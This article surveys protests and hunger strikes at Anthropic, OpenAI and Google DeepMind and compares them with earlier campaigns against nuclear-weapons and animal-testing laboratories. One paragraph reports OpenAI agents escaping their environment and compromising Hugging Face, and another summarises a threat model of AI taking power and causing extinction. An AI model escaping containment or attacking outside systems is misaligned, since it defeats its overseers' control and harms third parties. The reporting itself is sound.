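# Protests and hunger strikes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

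## The companies, the protest groups and the argument for stopping

Since May 2023, activists have protested outside AI companies' offices, calling for them to pause or end the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Most early demonstrations were small pickets. In September 2025, activists went on hunger strike outside Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. In 2026 there were larger marches, more arrests and another hunger strike. The protesters usually target Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the companies that have talked most openly about the dangers of what they are building.

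A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, and a frontier lab is a company that builds such models. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. OpenAI defines AGI more commercially, as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. A pause is a halt to building more capable frontier models until someone can show them to be safe. Some protesters want a permanent ban instead.

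### The companies and the 2023 statement

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory whose stated purpose was to make AGI benefit all of humanity. In its 2018 charter, it promised that if a safety-minded project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 as a company devoted to AI safety. Anthropic later published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need at each level of capability. Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in London in 2010. When they sold it to Google in 2014, they asked for an ethics board as part of the deal.

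On 30 May 2023 the chiefs of all three companies signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories declared in a single sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed, including Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman. The Center, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

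The sentence contains no estimate of how likely extinction is and no proposal for preventing it. Someone who put the chance at one in a hundred could sign it in good faith, as could someone who planned to keep building AI at full speed. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, another AI non-profit, had circulated a letter with a specific request, a six-month halt on AI training. Silicon Valley did not heed it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

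### The argument for stopping

The protest groups differ on tactics and on how much they want stopped, but they share an argument of roughly this shape:

1. The people who build frontier models themselves call the risk grave.
2. Nobody has shown how to control AI systems more capable than people.
3. Each company expects its rivals to carry on if it stops, so none of them stops.
4. People outside the companies must therefore press them to stop.

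Protesters who quote the AI developers' own warnings do not have to win a technical dispute about the risk. At a San Francisco march, the organiser Michaël Trazzi told local reporters that the heads of the labs themselves say the risk is real, Futurism reported. This argument is less persuasive to people who think the lab heads are exaggerating or who trust them to manage the danger. It is also incomplete, because the statement signed in 2023 did not explain how extinction would come about.

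*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes how AI could cause human extinction. It argues that humanity could probably survive AI-assisted repression and other misuse, terrible as these might be, and that the greater danger is systems capable enough to take power from people permanently. Those systems could then cause extinction deliberately, for instance to prevent humans from making rival AIs, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that do not include human survival.

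Whether anyone can prevent this depends partly on alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Here the protesters can cite the companies again. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios reported the remark in September. A month earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response. The episode is good evidence that a leading lab can lose control of its existing systems, but weaker evidence for the much larger claim that controlling superintelligence is impossible.

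Stop AI, the most radical of the groups, argues that nobody should ever build an AGI, because no experiment could show that it will stay safe forever. Hardly any technology could pass such a test. Stop AI applies it to AGI because it believes a mistake would end the species, a risk that even cures for cancer or a fix for the climate could not justify. People who reject that standard can still want a pause for the more modest reason that they think the companies are moving faster than their safety research.

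The two sides largely agree about competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among American AI developers that progress may soon require a slowdown but that no lab can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does best by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated.

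The final step of the argument is the weakest. If no company can realistically stop alone, a protest that persuaded only Anthropic might achieve little. The protesters therefore need a theory of change, an account of how their actions would achieve their goal. Some hope to show politicians that the public wants a halt, some to obstruct the companies directly, and some to get several company heads to make promises that would take effect at the same time.

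### The companies' reply

Anthropic has given the fullest version of the standard answer. It argues that someone is likely to build very powerful AI whatever any one company decides, so a company that takes the danger seriously should be at the frontier rather than leave that position to developers who care less. Such a company can test safety methods on the most advanced models and has more influence when governments write rules. Fortune (2026) also describes a long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage.

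This is a serious argument for a single lab deciding alone. But several labs can reason this way at once, and each one's progress then becomes part of the reason the others give for not stopping. A careful company that keeps up with the leaders probably also makes them hurry. The main dispute is whether its safety work outweighs the speed it adds, and it is hard to see how anyone could settle that from outside.

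The reply has much less force against a treaty that binds every lab than against a request that Anthropic close its frontier programme, as long as inspectors can detect cheating. Fortune notes that some experts favour an arrangement modelled on nuclear arms control. The companies have moved in that direction. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that in late July 2026 employees of the leading labs signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. Amodei and Pachocki signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The signatories wanted the option to slow down later but did not ask anyone to slow down now. Protesters want the companies to stop in the meantime, or at least to promise that they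 will stop together.

### PauseAI and PauseAI US

Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to found PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. Maxime Fournes is now its chief executive, and it has chapters in countries including Germany, Nigeria and Australia.

Its central demand is a global treaty. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) called for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. A system would count as more powerful if it met any one of three conditions:

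- it has more than 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model;
- its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations;
- its developers can expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

Under PauseAI's proposal, an international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would have to approve large training runs and the release of new models. Inspectors would look for secret training by tracking specialised chips, monitoring energy use and visiting data centres. Narrow systems, such as software that spots cancer in medical images, would be exempt. PauseAI thinks individual countries, above all the United States, can and should start now, but it does not expect companies or countries to give up their competitive position for long unless others do the same. The labs passed the GPT-4 threshold long ago, so the proposal, read literally, would now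 bar them from training another model of the kind they already sell unless they could guarantee its safety.

PauseAI has operated on less than $600,000 in total since 2023. Its largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). The institute says its own largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and it refuses money from large technology companies and from any company seeking to build AGI. PauseAI has been a registered Dutch charity since February 2024. According to its *Legal Information*, its income comes from donations, grants and merchandise, and its board members are unpaid.

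PauseAI US is a separate organisation founded by Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and came to the cause from animal-welfare research. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, her background is in AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, but she has become increasingly critical of both communities. PauseAI US both protests and lobbies Congress, and says the purpose of both is to show elected officials that cooperation not to build AGI is possible.

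In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, Elmore recalls that individual gifts of roughly $400 to $10,000 allowed her to leave her previous job, and that she also received a personal grant from Lightspeed. By late 2024 PauseAI US was budgeting $260,000 a year for salaries and perhaps $40,000 for everything else. One fundraiser brought in $100,000, which the group estimated was more than a third of what it needed for 2025. Its budget is tiny compared with those of the companies, which helps explain why volunteers do so much of the work.

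Both organisations forbid violence and require their members to obey the law. In a statement that circulated with a WIRED report in November 2025, PauseAI US said that its volunteers sign a commitment to nonviolence and lawful conduct, that organisers turn away signs with imagery such as blood, and that one volunteer at each protest is assigned to keep the pavement clear.

In 2026 Fournes told supporters by email that PauseAI no longer endorsed the leadership of PauseAI US, saying that attacking people's character is incompatible with a commitment to nonviolence. Elmore holds that it is wrong to work for the AI companies or to defend them, and that nobody can make this criticism politely. On the forum thread *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, several commenters found it absurd to treat criticism of character as a kind of violence, while others wrote that Elmore's hostility had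 damaged the movement or made them hesitate to join.

### No AGI and Stop AI

Stop AI, a separate group, formed after an earlier quarrel over breaking the law. Sam Kirchner organised protests under the name No AGI, and in February 2024 he and PauseAI US held a joint protest outside OpenAI. Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, a veteran of climate and abortion-rights protests, then wanted to chain themselves to OpenAI's doors. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. The two men founded Stop AI the same year.

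Stop AI practises civil disobedience, which means openly breaking a law without violence and accepting the risk of arrest. Its members have blocked OpenAI's entrances, and police have arrested some of them. The group calls on governments to ban AGI permanently, destroy every existing model at least as capable as GPT-4, and disband companies devoted solely to building general-purpose AI. It would eventually restrict all neural networks, the type of program behind modern AI, to 10<sup>12</sup> operations of training. This limit is meant to leave room for some specialised tools, but the proposal seems to confuse a total number of operations with a computer's speed per second. A single modern graphics chip performs 10<sup>12</sup> operations in well under a second, so the limit would rule out almost every neural network in use, including the medical software that PauseAI would spare.

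Stop AI's plan draws on research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, which it cites for the claim that peaceful movements very often succeed when 3.5% of a population actively supports them. In the United States that would be about 12 million people. The research concerned campaigns to bring down governments, and the figure may not apply to the regulation of an industry. Stop AI has also suggested that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. One of its organisers was more cautious in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), describing a blockade as a way to hinder the company and win public attention, with many other communities needed to do the rest of the work.

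Neither founder is still with Stop AI. Morgan (2026) writes in *Inside the AI resistance* that Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, but Goldman reports that Stop AI later said it had removed both men that year. The group expelled Kirchner in November, after he assaulted another member who had refused him access to its funds. It is unclear where those funds came from. The current leaders have kept the commitment to nonviolent direct action, but they focus less exclusively on extinction and talk more about surveillance, job losses and autonomous weapons.

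### Stop the AI Race

Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher who took part in the 2025 hunger strikes, leads Stop the AI Race. The group asks the head of every major lab for a conditional pause pledge, a public promise to stop building more capable models if every other major lab credibly does the same. The novelist Robin Sloan, who joined one of its San Francisco marches, was drawn by a simple demand that the companies could conceivably meet. He wrote that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general.

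The demand allows for the companies' point about competition, since no lab would have to stop alone. It does not settle who would check compliance or what would count as a major lab. The group has not limited its appeals to company chiefs. In September 2026, when Washington had not answered the labs' own calls for intervention, Trazzi announced in *Michael Trazzi's quick takes* a march to San Francisco's City Hall to ask the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause within the city.

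## Earlier protests at nuclear weapons and biomedical laboratories

People protested outside laboratories decades before anyone picketed an AI company. The closest precedents are campaigns against nuclear weapons and animal experiments, in which protesters went to the laboratories and demanded that the research stop. A few campaigns succeeded, but more often the work continued, in one case under a new owner.

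### Missile guidance at MIT, 1969

Engineers at the Instrumentation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed the guidance systems for the Apollo Moon landings and for the US Navy's nuclear missiles. The laboratory had more than 2,000 employees, about half of them on NASA contracts. Student activists objected mainly to its work on Poseidon, a submarine-launched missile with several warheads that could strike separate targets, because they expected such missiles to speed up the arms race. The Instrumentation Laboratory and Lincoln Laboratory, MIT's other big defence centre, accounted for almost 70% of the $176 million that MIT spent on research in fiscal 1969, according to Time's *M.I.T. and the Pentagon*.

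A student group, the Science Action Coordinating Committee, planned a one-day research strike for 4 March. Many professors thought it naive and distanced themselves. Bunk's *Speaking Truth to Power*, an excerpt from a book review, describes a compromise in which faculty organised a day of talks with the administration's approval, and students could choose to attend or strike.

In April students marched on the laboratory. Its founder, Charles Stark Draper, met them and invited some of them to lunch, and the march became an outdoor discussion, according to *Draper at 25* (1998), the laboratory's own anniversary history by Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag. The student committee then asked MIT's president, Howard Johnson, to suspend all weapons research. He refused, but he appointed a panel of students, faculty and laboratory staff to review both laboratories, and MIT took on no new classified projects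 during the review.

By October the protesters had won a concession from Johnson, who announced that MIT would not renew the Instrumentation Laboratory's contract for the guidance of Polaris and Poseidon missiles. More than 95% of the faculty voted to keep both laboratories provisionally while they looked for civilian work, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Professors Vote to Maintain Tie With Defense* (1969).

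The biggest demonstrations came after this concession. The November Action Coalition, an alliance of about 25 radical groups from the Boston area, wanted all war research to end. On 4 November, more than 1,000 people rallied at MIT. The institute had obtained a court order against force and disruption, and the crowd voted not to occupy the administration's offices (Sternhell, *1000 Protestors at M.I.T. Ask End to War Research*, 1969). The next morning, 375 people linked arms outside the laboratory's entrances and shoved back employees who tried to get in. After about two hours, 200 to 300 police officers cleared the street. *Police Rout NAC Pickets In Protest at M. I. T. Lab* (Sternhell, 1969) reported 15 minor injuries and one arrest, and described some Boston officers clubbing demonstrators who were already retreating. The laboratory reopened that morning.

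Few people on campus supported the militants. Time reported that the faculty had given Johnson a standing ovation for promising to call in the civil authorities against violence, and that the undergraduate senate endorsed his position.

Even so, in May 1970 Johnson announced that MIT would give up the Instrumentation Laboratory, by then renamed after Draper, because its programme conflicted with a new policy against developing operational weapons. The laboratory became an independent non-profit company on 1 July 1973, while MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory.

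Draper continued its missile work, and its engineers designed the guidance system for Trident I, which the Navy deployed in 1979. Around that time, a third of the company's directors had MIT affiliations and more than 300 MIT students a year worked or studied there, according to Wiltshire's *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*. Protesters were still handing out leaflets at the building every Monday. Morgan and colleagues write that independence gave the laboratory advantages including quicker decisions and the right to charge a fee on its contracts. The company still works on the Navy's strategic missiles, according to Draper's *Navy Strategic Systems*.

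Many of the student activists had wanted MIT to keep the laboratory and turn it to peaceful purposes. When MIT separated from the laboratory instead, it ended its own responsibility for the missiles but lost whatever power it had to redirect the work.

It is uncertain how much of this the protests caused. The reviewer whom Bunk excerpts argues that the administration seriously considered removing the laboratory only after students tried to storm the building in the spring of 1969. That is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's account of a lunch and a discussion in April, and the November blockade came after the panel had reported. The protests probably forced Johnson to take up the question, but disagreement about whether secret weapons research belonged in a university may then have mattered as much as the protests did.

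### The Livermore blockades, 1982–83

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, east of Oakland, California, and its older rival at Los Alamos, New Mexico, had between them designed every nuclear weapon in the American arsenal. The University of California managed both for the federal government. In October 1981 activists in Berkeley founded the Livermore Action Group, which sought global nuclear disarmament, the demilitarisation of American society and a fairer distribution of wealth.

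At dawn on 21 June 1982, supporters of the Livermore Action Group blocked every entrance to the Livermore laboratory. When police took one line of people away, another formed a little further down the road, wrote Stallone, a participant, in *Blockading the Bombmakers* (1982). It was the fifth blockade since February and by far the largest. Over two days, 7,000 people demonstrated and police arrested 1,360 (Ets-Hokin, *Finding aid to the Livermore Action Group records*, 2022).

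The Christian Science Monitor's *Why arms protesters in US turn to civil disobedience* reported the laboratory's reply. Jack Kahn, an associate director, said that employees and protesters had similar goals, but that peace required negotiating from strength. The newspaper also reported that California's governor, Jerry Brown, had tried without success to persuade the university's board of regents to give up the weapons laboratories.

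The group blockaded Livermore again in June 1983, and many of those arrested spent about two weeks in custody. Waging Nonviolence's *Livermore, thirty years on* (2012) reports that one of them told the judge he had known hardly anything about the issue beforehand and that workshops in detention had made him an anti-nuclear activist. But the blockade had 20% fewer participants than the year before. Haber, one of the group's organisers, explained why in *Livermore Action Group Adopts New Strategy, Fall 1983* (1983). Thirty or forty people did most of the organising for a network of more than 2,000 activists, and the group treated those who could get arrested most often as heroes, which put off people with jobs and families. Haber wanted to keep civil disobedience but add legal demonstrations, education and local organising.

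The group adopted a modified version of the plan, but it did not reverse the decline. Organisers held no Livermore blockade in 1984 because they feared it would be a smaller repeat of earlier years, and the group dissolved in 1985. The wider local movement also used ballot initiatives and lobbied in Washington, but its members came mostly from one part of the middle class, according to *Testing times*, a dissertation on the laboratory and its opponents.

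Ten years after the 1982 blockade, a protester arrested there wrote in *Can the Scientists of War Turn to Peace?*, published in The Christian Science Monitor, that few of the protesters' ideas had got past the front gate at the time. By 1992 the weapons laboratories were looking for civilian work because the superpowers were cutting their arsenals. The wider peace movement may deserve some credit for those cuts, but the blockades in particular are much harder to credit.

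People still protest at Livermore. On 6 August 2025, the 80th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, about 100 people gathered at a gate and nine blocked the entrance (Kelley and Yundt, *Nine people block entrance to Livermore Lab*, 2025).

This history is evidence against Stop AI's hope of stopping AGI with barricades. The Livermore blockaders were numerous, disciplined and willing to go to jail, but they only delayed people on their way to work.

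### Hunger strikes against nuclear weapons, 1983 and 2007

On 6 August 1983 activists in five countries began an open-ended hunger strike called the Fast for Life. They said they would eat again only when the arms talks in Geneva showed that the nuclear build-up would halt. The fast drew wide press coverage, and thousands fasted for shorter periods or demonstrated in support. But meeting the demand required both superpowers to change policy, and the fasters had little influence over either. They ended the strike without securing a halt, and that November the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles.

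Students at the University of California planned a much more modest hunger strike in 2007. For five years the Coalition to Demilitarize the University of California had campaigned against the university's role at Livermore and Los Alamos, where the government was planning a new generation of warheads. On 9 May more than 40 people on four campuses stopped eating. They demanded that the regents use their 17 May meeting to debate a resolution to cut ties with the laboratories, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. At Santa Barbara about 80 people marched, and 15 of them began the fast in a tent camp outside the administration building, the student newspaper Daily Nexus (2007) reported. On the fourth day one striker went to hospital with malnutrition and left three hours later, according to the Santa Barbara Independent (2007).

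Collonge, one of the Berkeley fasters, explains in *Awakening the Conscience of Nuclear Scientists* that some of them had checked their plan against Gandhi's rules for fasting. Under those rules, a fast should be a last resort in a nonviolent campaign. The person fasting should have self-control and the community's respect, the demand should be achievable, and the people who receive it should care about the faster. The students thought they met these conditions because the regents were responsible for their welfare and could easily put an item on an agenda.

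The regents did not debate the resolution. Students sat down in the meeting, and police arrested 13 of them. Immediately afterwards, several regents offered to meet the leaders of the nine-day strike, the first time any regent had done so. The university still had its contracts when the coalition disbanded in 2010.

Collonge nevertheless called the fast a possible turning point, citing new recruits, sympathetic newspaper coverage and contact with individual regents. These were real gains for a student group, but they did not last long enough to change the university's policy. The regents may also have seen the demand as larger than the fasters did. Daily Nexus described it as a call for the university to end its involvement with the laboratories. The regents had no intention of doing that, so they had little reason to schedule a debate about it.

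### Animal experiments, from pickets to intimidation

The clearest success among these cases was a campaign that began in New York in 1976. Researchers at the American Museum of Natural History were damaging cats' brains and senses to study the effects on their sexual behaviour. Henry Spira, a teacher and former union activist, led the campaign, whose one immediate aim was to end these experiments. Demonstrators picketed the museum at weekends for more than a year, while Spira's group placed advertisements and encouraged people to complain to the museum and to Congress, which funded the research through the National Institutes of Health. The museum stopped the experiments in 1977.

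Spira had picked his target well. The museum depended on public goodwill and public money, and it could stop its research on cats without changing anything else it did. Picketers could explain in one sentence what was happening to the cats upstairs, and many of the visitors they met had children with them.

British campaigners in the 1990s mixed lawful protest with crime. Consort Kennels in Hereford bred beagles for laboratories until 1997, when daily demonstrations and raids by the Animal Liberation Front, a clandestine network, led it to close after ten months. The same organisers then campaigned against Hill Grove Farm in Oxfordshire, the country's last commercial breeder of laboratory cats. Over two years police arrested at least 350 people there, courts jailed 21 for public order offences, and the authorities spent £2.8 million on policing and imposed a five-mile exclusion zone. The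 owner retired in August 1999, and an animal welfare charity took away 800 cats.

Barry Horne was serving an 18-year sentence for planting incendiary devices in shops when he went on hunger strike in October 1998 to press the government for a public inquiry into animal testing. His supporters said Labour had promised the inquiry before it won the 1997 election. While he fasted, a group called the Animal Rights Militia threatened to murder several people if he died, and ministers refused to negotiate under threat. Horne ended the strike after 68 days without winning the inquiry. He died of organ failure in November 2001 after further hunger strikes. His demand was fairly modest, and the government could have granted it, but the bombs and death threats made that very difficult politically.

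In 1999 the organisers of the Consort and Hill Grove campaigns founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty. Their target, Huntingdon Life Sciences, was Europe's largest contract animal-testing company and used around 75,000 animals a year. Covert footage had shown its staff punching and shaking beagles. The campaigners set out to close the company by cutting it off from its banks, insurers, customers and shareholders.

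Much of this was lawful, since activists may publish evidence of cruelty, picket a bank or ask a shareholder to sell. But people in the campaign also sent hoax bombs and threats, made false accusations of child abuse, and damaged homes and cars. In 2001 masked men beat Huntingdon's managing director with pickaxe handles. Several banks and other firms cut ties with the company, but it is impossible to say how many did so because of the arguments and how many out of fear.

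The British government decided to keep Huntingdon open and arranged for the Bank of England to give it an account when commercial banks would not. In 2005 Parliament made it a specific offence to use crimes or certain other unlawful acts to interfere with a company's contracts in order to harm an animal research organisation. The United States passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act the following year. In 2009 an English court jailed seven activists for four to eleven years for conspiracy to blackmail. Huntingdon was still in business when the campaign shut down in 2014.

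Harassment had helped to close a kennel and a farm, both small businesses that the state had little reason to rescue. When the harassment targeted a company that ministers considered important to the pharmaceutical industry, the state defended it with the police, the central bank and new criminal law. Peaceful campaigners against animal testing then faced the same laws and suspicion.

### Comparing the cases

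Four features help explain these outcomes: how narrow the demand was, whether the target could grant it, how much the public sympathised, and whether someone else could carry on the work. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and some are well known because the campaigns won or turned violent.

| Case | Demand | Could the target grant it? | Public sympathy | Could others carry on? | Outcome |
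|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, 1969 | End weapons research at MIT | Yes | Limited on campus | Yes | MIT gave up one laboratory; its missile work continued |
| Museum cats, 1976–77 | End one set of experiments | Yes | Broad | Yes, but with little reason to | Experiments ended |
| Livermore, 1982–83 | Nuclear disarmament | No | Broad for a weapons freeze, narrower for blockades | Yes | No change at the laboratory |
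| Horne, 1998 | Public inquiry into animal testing | Yes | Damaged by bombs and threats | Does not apply | No inquiry |
| Huntingdon, 1999–2014 | Close the company | Only by going out of business | Damaged by violence | Yes | Company survived |
| University of California, 2007 | Debate on cutting ties with weapons laboratories | Yes | Support from some students and faculty | Yes | No debate; some regents offered to meet |

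Only the museum campaign had a narrow demand, a decision-maker able to meet it, and broad sympathy. The first two were not enough by themselves, because the students of 2007 had both and lost. Broad sympathy was not strictly necessary, since MIT gave up its laboratory even though most of the campus opposed the militants. However, MIT's protesters could not stop other people from building the missiles.

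### How far the comparison holds for AI companies

PauseAI models its proposed treaty on nuclear inspection. The protests at laboratories are a less encouraging precedent than nuclear inspection. AI companies resemble the laboratories much more in some ways than in others.

AI protesters can choose a narrow demand. Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban is closer to the Livermore Action Group's programme, while the conditional pause pledge is something a company chief could announce in an afternoon. But the regents' refusal to hold a debate shows that a small request can meet the same resistance as the larger one behind it. The museum could end its cat experiments without giving up its main work, whereas building frontier models is the main business of Anthropic and OpenAI, so even a conditional promise to stop would put that business in question. Google has other businesses, which might make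 a pause at DeepMind easier to survive, though still painful.

The heads of AI companies have about as much authority over their laboratories as Johnson had over MIT's, but they also have investors and customers to satisfy. A more important difference may be that the activists at MIT and the fasters of 2007 belonged to the universities they were addressing, and could at least claim that the institution owed them a hearing. Most people who protest outside an AI company's office have no such claim, though its employees do. The company would also find those employees harder to replace than MIT would have found a few hundred student demonstrators.

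The animal campaigns won public sympathy that AI protesters would find difficult to match. Passers-by in New York could picture an injured cat, and few of them gained anything from the research. The harm that AI protesters fear most lies in the future, and many passers-by use the companies' products. The protests against nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. California's voters approved a call for a nuclear weapons freeze in 1982, yet fewer people came to blockade Livermore a year later. People who agree with a cause may still be unwilling to miss a day's work or spend two weeks in custody for it.

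Competition is the most discouraging part of the comparison. The museum had no rivals trying to finish its experiments on cats first, but if one frontier lab closed, its staff could join competing labs and its customers could switch within days. If Google sold DeepMind because of protests, the result would closely resemble MIT's divestment, with the same researchers doing the same work for an owner who might be less sensitive to criticism. None of the campaigns at individual laboratories tested a pledge that binds every competitor. The Fast for Life came closest because its demand covered both superpowers, but neither superpower met it.

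Governments that consider AI companies economically or militarily important would have at least as much reason to protect them from intimidation as Britain had to protect Huntingdon Life Sciences.

The AI protesters have one advantage over Livermore's critics. Kahn defended the laboratory's weapons as a way to keep the peace, and people who thought the weapons themselves were the danger had to establish that danger themselves. Anthropic defends its place at the frontier in much the same way, but its chief executive, like those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

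## The first pickets at AI company offices, 2023

The first protests at AI companies were tiny compared with the Livermore blockades. Over six days in May 2023, activists picketed Google DeepMind in London, OpenAI in San Francisco and Microsoft in Brussels, and then confronted OpenAI's Sam Altman at a talk in London. Recorded turnouts ranged from two people to about six.

### DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft

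Alistair Stewart, a master's student at University College London, organised the DeepMind picket. PauseAI (2023) planned two hours outside the company's offices on Friday 19 May and three hours on the evening of Monday 22 May. On the weekend in between, the volunteers would look for recruits outside an effective altruism conference. They called for a moratorium on developing AGI. Suggested slogans included "Solve alignment first" and "Global AI summit, now".

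Stewart wanted respectful conversations with DeepMind's employees and an informative, even humorous tone. He asked people to make their own placards because he was short of time and unsure which messages would work best. He hoped for up to 30 people and thought the picket might become weekly. Foot, a local reporter, later remembered it as a "two-man demo" in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*. There seems to be no record of what DeepMind's staff thought of it. PauseAI's list of protests has no other 2023 entry for DeepMind, although three later entries give the place only as "London".

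A planned three-day picket at OpenAI's headquarters began on Saturday 20 May, when few employees were likely to be at work. In its announcement, *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* (2023), PauseAI called for an international AI safety summit. It said OpenAI had the most powerful models and had sped up AI development by opening them to plugins, which connect a model to other software. It also expressed "a lot of respect" for OpenAI's work and staff, and described the company as perfectly placed to support a pause. Nobody appears to have recorded how many people came, or whether any employee spoke to them.

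The Brussels protest is better documented. *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels* (Volpicelli, 2023) reports that on 23 May, five people stood outside Microsoft's lobbying office while the company hosted an event on AI. One carried a placard that read "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable". Another worked for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch foundation that studies threats to human survival. They chose Microsoft because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

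In its press release for the Brussels protest, PauseAI (2023) asked for a summit because neither companies nor countries would want to pause first, which is much the same reason it later gave for a treaty. The group was therefore protesting at a company's office to address politicians. Its founder, Joep Meindertsma, had arranged to meet a European Commission official that day, though the meeting did not go ahead as planned. Microsoft responded in a statement that everyone building or using AI had a collective obligation to do so responsibly, but did not mention a pause.

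The press release overstated some of its evidence. It said half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that superhuman AI would end humanity. A day later, Fortune paraphrased Stewart, who was apparently citing the same survey, as saying that 48% saw such a chance of human extinction "or other grave threats", so the figure was not an estimate of extinction alone.

### Which protest came first

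PauseAI's list puts its protests at DeepMind and OpenAI before the one in Brussels, and reports from the time support this order. Volpicelli's article on the Brussels protest says that the group had already organised similar ones near DeepMind and outside OpenAI. Kahn's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance*, published in Fortune on 24 May 2023, says that PauseAI had begun picketing DeepMind earlier that week. However, Goldman, writing in Fortune in 2026, calls Brussels PauseAI's first protest, and PauseAI's *About Us* calls it the group's first public action.

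The Brussels protest was therefore third. The DeepMind picket was probably first, although only PauseAI's own records show anyone there on the Friday, and Kahn's report fits the Monday session better. If the Friday picket went ahead, the San Francisco organisers were wrong to claim that theirs would be the first protest in history about AI safety.

The later accounts may reflect how loosely organised PauseAI was. Volpicelli put its online group at about 140 members, and local volunteers could act under its name with little central direction. The Brussels protest may have been the first that Meindertsma ran himself.

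### Altman meets the protesters

On 24 May, Altman spoke at UCL during a world tour. The queue for the 985-seat auditorium passed about half a dozen young men with signs. One of the men used a megaphone to accuse Altman of having a Messiah complex. Their signs included "don't build AGI" and "our future, our choice", according to The Verge's *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause*.

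Stewart had helped to organise this protest too, but he told Kahn that his group was not affiliated with PauseAI, even though he had just organised PauseAI's picket at DeepMind. By October a local newspaper was describing him as one of PauseAI's British founders. PauseAI's list marks the UCL protest as unofficial. The protesters made much the same demand, for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 until researchers had solved alignment.

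Gideon Futerman, an Oxford student, told The Verge that if Altman was overselling his technology, it already did enough harm that someone should probably stop it, and if he really was building general intelligence, the dangers were far bigger. The first claim needs evidence of present harms, and many people in the queue were happily sharing their experiences of ChatGPT.

On stage, Altman called the alignment of superintelligent systems "a technically solvable problem". Afterwards he spoke to the protesters outside for a minute or so about OpenAI's approach of developing safeguards alongside more capable models. Stewart said the conversation left him "slightly more worried than I was before".

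Business Insider's *Sam Altman debated the safety of AI with an Oxford University student* (2023), relaying a report in The Guardian, describes a fuller exchange after Altman spoke to an Oxford business society. Students held signs calling on him to "stop the AGI suicide race". One asked why anyone should take the risk of building AGI if he and Altman both thought it could be significantly dangerous. Altman agreed that a race towards AGI was bad, but said that safety could come only with "capability progress", meaning that researchers have to build stronger systems to learn how they work. His answer explains how OpenAI hoped to reduce the risk, but not why the company should take it, which was the student's question.

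The society's event took place at a London hotel on 23 May, according to VC Cafe's *Impressions from Sam Altman's talk in London* (2023), so Altman probably met protesters on two consecutive days, though the two reports could describe a single meeting. He is the only company chief known to have talked with protesters that spring.

### From Parliament Square to Bletchley Park

After May, the protesters focused more on governments. PauseAI lists protests at the United Nations building in New York on 3 June and in London's Parliament Square on 8 June, followed by Melbourne on 16 June, London on 29 June and 13 and 18 July, and the Netherlands on 11 August.

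Protests returned to company offices on 29 September, when Holly Elmore, who later founded PauseAI US, led one at Meta's building in San Francisco. She described it the following month in jacobjacob's *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, a conversation on the forum LessWrong. The protest's main message was that Meta should not share its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and the company cannot take the copy back.

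Elmore had thought this message was simple, and she was astonished by how much it confused people. Some disliked the activist tone, others found it too technical, and someone on Twitter implied that she was racist for supposedly claiming that foreign companies could not build equally powerful models. Afterward, she preferred the broader request to pause AI, which she thought was harder to misread.

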